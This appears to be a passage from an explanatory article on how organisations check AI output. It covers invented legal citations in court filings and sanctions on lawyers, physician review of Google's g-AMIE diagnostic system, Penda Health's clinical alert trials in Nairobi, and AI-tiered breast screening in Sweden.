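As in the formula for expected harm, $N$ is the number of uses (here, filings drafted with AI), $e$ is the error rate and $m$ is the chance that an error gets through. $d$ is the chance that a court notices the problem and discusses it in a decision that Charlotin finds. A rule requiring lawyers to verify citations is meant to lower $m$. If AI use quadruples while the rule cuts $m$ by 60%, the count still rises by 60%, even though the rule is working well.

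AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But nobody knows $N$ for court filings, and $d$ is uncertain too. Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss AI in more than a passing reference, and warns that the database doesn't track all fake citations. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it combines suspected and confirmed cases, according to its title page.

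For the same reason, the split between lawyers and other people doesn't show whether professional rules help. Lawyers appear in fewer US cases, but they may also file fewer AI-drafted documents. Rule 11 binds both groups in federal civil cases, so the split doesn't compare people bound by a rule with people who aren't.

### The fall in 2026

The quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen, however. Charlotin has recorded 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He told Robert that the main reason was better models and tools. That corresponds to a lower $e$ in the formula, which would reduce the count even if lawyers checked no more carefully.

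Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 on 16 December 2025. A few of the other 254 may date from the last two weeks of that year, but most are presumably older decisions that he found later. If he finds as many for the third quarter of 2026, its 86-case gap with the first quarter could close.

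Some evidence also counts against the explanation that models have improved. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that early GPT-4o models invented far fewer legal citations than GPT-3.5 models, but that GPT-5.1 did significantly worse, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases, which take longer to check. However, GPT-5.1 is several versions old, so models released since could still explain the fall.

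To separate these causes, researchers would have to check filings directly instead of waiting for judges to complain about them. Yin (2026) did this for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Non-existent references rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely, reaching a conservatively estimated 146,932 in 2025. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. These checks take place before publication, just as a lawyer's check takes place before filing, but they evidently seldom include looking up every reference.

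A similar audit could test a court rule, such as the verification rule that the Eastern District of Texas adopted in December 2023. Researchers could look up every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after that date, both there and in a district without such a rule. If invented citations grew more slowly in the Eastern District, the rule would be a likely reason. No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of this kind yet.

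### A firm that already had a policy

Individual cases can show how a policy fails, but not how often it works. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with a generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

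The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He knew the rule and was responsible for it, but still didn't follow it. Brinsa reports that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and didn't penalise the firm. The policy may still have been useful, since colleagues who followed it may have removed many invented citations before they reached a court.

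The failed correction matters as much as the original mistake. The cases in the brief were real and the quotation marks were gone, so no automatic lookup would have caught the corrected version, and someone had to read the decisions. A similar correction in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, in Oregon's federal court, deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill, and the resulting penalties and fees came to $110,204, the largest sum for a US lawyer in the database.

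Finding an error doesn't help if the person who finds it keeps quiet. In a Colorado case, People v. Crabill, the lawyer discovered the invented citations before the hearing, said nothing to the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. A firm's policy therefore needs to cover what happens after someone finds a mistake, including who tells the court and who rechecks the argument.

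Penalties give lawyers a reason to comply, although most are modest. In 2023, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in Mata v. Avianca, the best-known early case, after two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The median is $3,000 among the 158 US lawyers' cases with a recorded sum. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases, or about one in five. Courts have also said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. Whether these penalties deter other lawyers is unknown, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI.

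Some organisations restrict which tools their staff may use instead of specifying how to check the output. The court data suggest that an approved list isn't enough. Of the 117 cases involving US lawyers that name a tool, about 57 involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers. We can't use these numbers to rank the tools by safety, because popular tools will appear more often and most entries don't name a tool. But they show that invented material has reached courts through specialist products too.

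### Physician approval before patients get advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes Google's g-AMIE, which implements the middle tier (use after review) in software. The system interviews a patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. One component asks the questions, and another checks every reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

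The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, two groups of clinicians interviewed the same actors under the same ban on giving advice, and experienced physicians reviewed their notes without knowing who had written them.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
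| Messages the reviewing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The restriction mostly held. Raters flagged possible advice in 10% of g-AMIE's interviews but never judged that it had definitely given any. In one flagged interview, it suggested that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The clinicians' results are probably a poor guide to their ability, because they had no training in this unusual way of working and physicians normally combine taking a history with giving advice.

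Physicians reviewed all three groups, so the comparison with clinicians doesn't show what the approval step achieved. Independent raters provided a more direct test by judging the notes before and after the physicians edited them. The published percentages imply that editing improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The edits didn't significantly improve the appropriateness of the diagnoses or treatment plans.

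That result is disappointing for a rule that relies on approval, but it calls for caution. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by removing its reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have preferred notes that kept them. The researchers doubt that the usual ways of rating notes suit those written by AI. They also report that the reviewing physicians consistently corrected invented details. Errors in detail can affect a diagnosis. In one scenario, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

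Approval took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study, so a clinic could use it to see more patients even if editing adds little to the diagnosis. But the patients in the approval study were actors, so it can't show whether approval prevents harm.

### Clinicians who could reject the advice

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of its care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads their notes during a visit and comments on them. The comments affect the patient's care only if the clinician decides to act on them.

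*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get the system's advice. The physicians found hallucinations, defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 visits (3.4%). In one, the clinician used "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model interpreted it as "female genital circumcision".

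Potentially harmful advice was more common, at 115 visits (7.8%), because advice can be dangerous without containing an invented fact. It might recommend an unsuitable drug or leave out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully adopted the advice in 25 of these visits, partly adopted it in 42 and kept it out of their final notes in the other 48 (42%), a rate within the range that most laboratory studies of reviewers have found.

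The model's harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 visits, but follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result. In 118 visits, the model removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes. That suggests a net benefit, but the audit had no comparison group and the risks may not have been equally serious. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits, so they were also ignoring a lot of good advice.

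### Green, yellow and red alerts

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically and grades its comments. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem and interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. These tiers set how much attention the clinician must give each comment and don't restrict who may use it.

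*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with 49 who didn't, over 39,849 visits. The assignment was effectively random within each clinic. The tool ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

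The results changed a great deal after the first month:

| | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Visits ending with an unresolved red alert, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% | fell to 20% |
| Visits ending with an unresolved red alert, clinicians without it (alerts hidden) | 35–40% | about 40% |
| Fewer diagnostic errors with the tool | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Fewer treatment errors with the tool | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

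At first, clinicians who saw the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as clinicians who never saw them. Penda responded by appointing respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and by telling clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. By the end, many clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts. But the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention.

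Penda also sped up the software during the first month, after finding that slow responses were arriving too late to be useful, so the improvement can't be credited to coaching alone. Either way, requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning wasn't enough to make them act on it.

The frequency of alerts also mattered. In early tests, red alerts appeared whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing questions were reasonable, but answering them all would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. If a system puts too many outputs in its strictest tier, people start to ignore that tier.

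Physicians rated the visits from written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be an improvement in record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

### What happened to the patients

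*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured patients' health directly. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

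Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician didn't. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failure. The result also makes a large benefit unlikely, because the estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

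Clinicians wrote better notes with the tool, as in the earlier study, and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Patients' health did not measurably differ, possibly because most patients recover from a minor illness regardless of what their clinician records. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The researchers cite one estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

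Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, clinicians must have disregarded good advice, at least in part, in most of those cases.

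Laboratory studies have mostly focused on people who rely too much on a model. Staff at Penda also ignored advice they should have accepted, and a policy that only warns staff against trusting AI could make that worse. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so a trial with coaching might find a larger effect on patients.

### The price of checking and of withholding

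Review takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. In the earlier Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Most of the extra time came in visits where the model commented often. Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, so preventing each one took about an hour of clinicians' time, although the reviews done in that hour also prevented some treatment errors. In the randomised trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians there may have spent less time on the alerts because nobody was coaching them to respond, but the two studies may also have measured time differently.

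Banning the tool would also have drawbacks, and the groups without it give some idea of how large they would be. If the physicians' ratings are right, clinicians in those groups made about 19% more diagnostic errors than they would have made with the tool. The trial suggests a smaller effect on patients' health, since withholding the tool caused at most about 13 extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients and possibly none.

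Penda's safety reports include more serious cases. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the tool. It was running in the background, hidden from the clinician, and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant died after seeing a clinician who did have access, during the first month, when red alerts weren't reliably visible. The tool had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert.

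Reviewers thought visible alerts might have prevented harm in three of the five reported incidents among clinicians without the tool. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 40% of all visits in that group ended with a hidden red alert. We would expect a red alert in about two of the five incidents even if the alerts were unrelated to them.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

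The best evidence that an organisation can safely match the amount of review to the risk comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial compared this with a system that used an AI's risk score for each scan to decide whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI analyses images and doesn't generate text, so it can't hallucinate in the sense used here, but it can give a low score to a scan that shows cancer.

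Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two readers, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial had shown 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

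Unlike the court data, this trial compared similar groups with and without the policy and counted the cancers that each approach missed. It doesn't isolate the effect of tiering, because radiologists in the AI group also had the AI's help reading the scans, which may explain why they found more cancers. But tiering removed a large share of the human review, and the programme as a whole still detected at least as many cancers as screening without it.

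A similar policy for a language model would need a risk score that is just as reliable. Penda's colours partly serve as one. When the last alert about a diagnosis was red, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. A clinic with too few senior physicians to review every visit would therefore do better to review the red ones first. But it couldn't safely skip the green ones, since about one in five contained an error. For decisions about which tests to order, the colours didn't help, because error rates were about 30% for all three.
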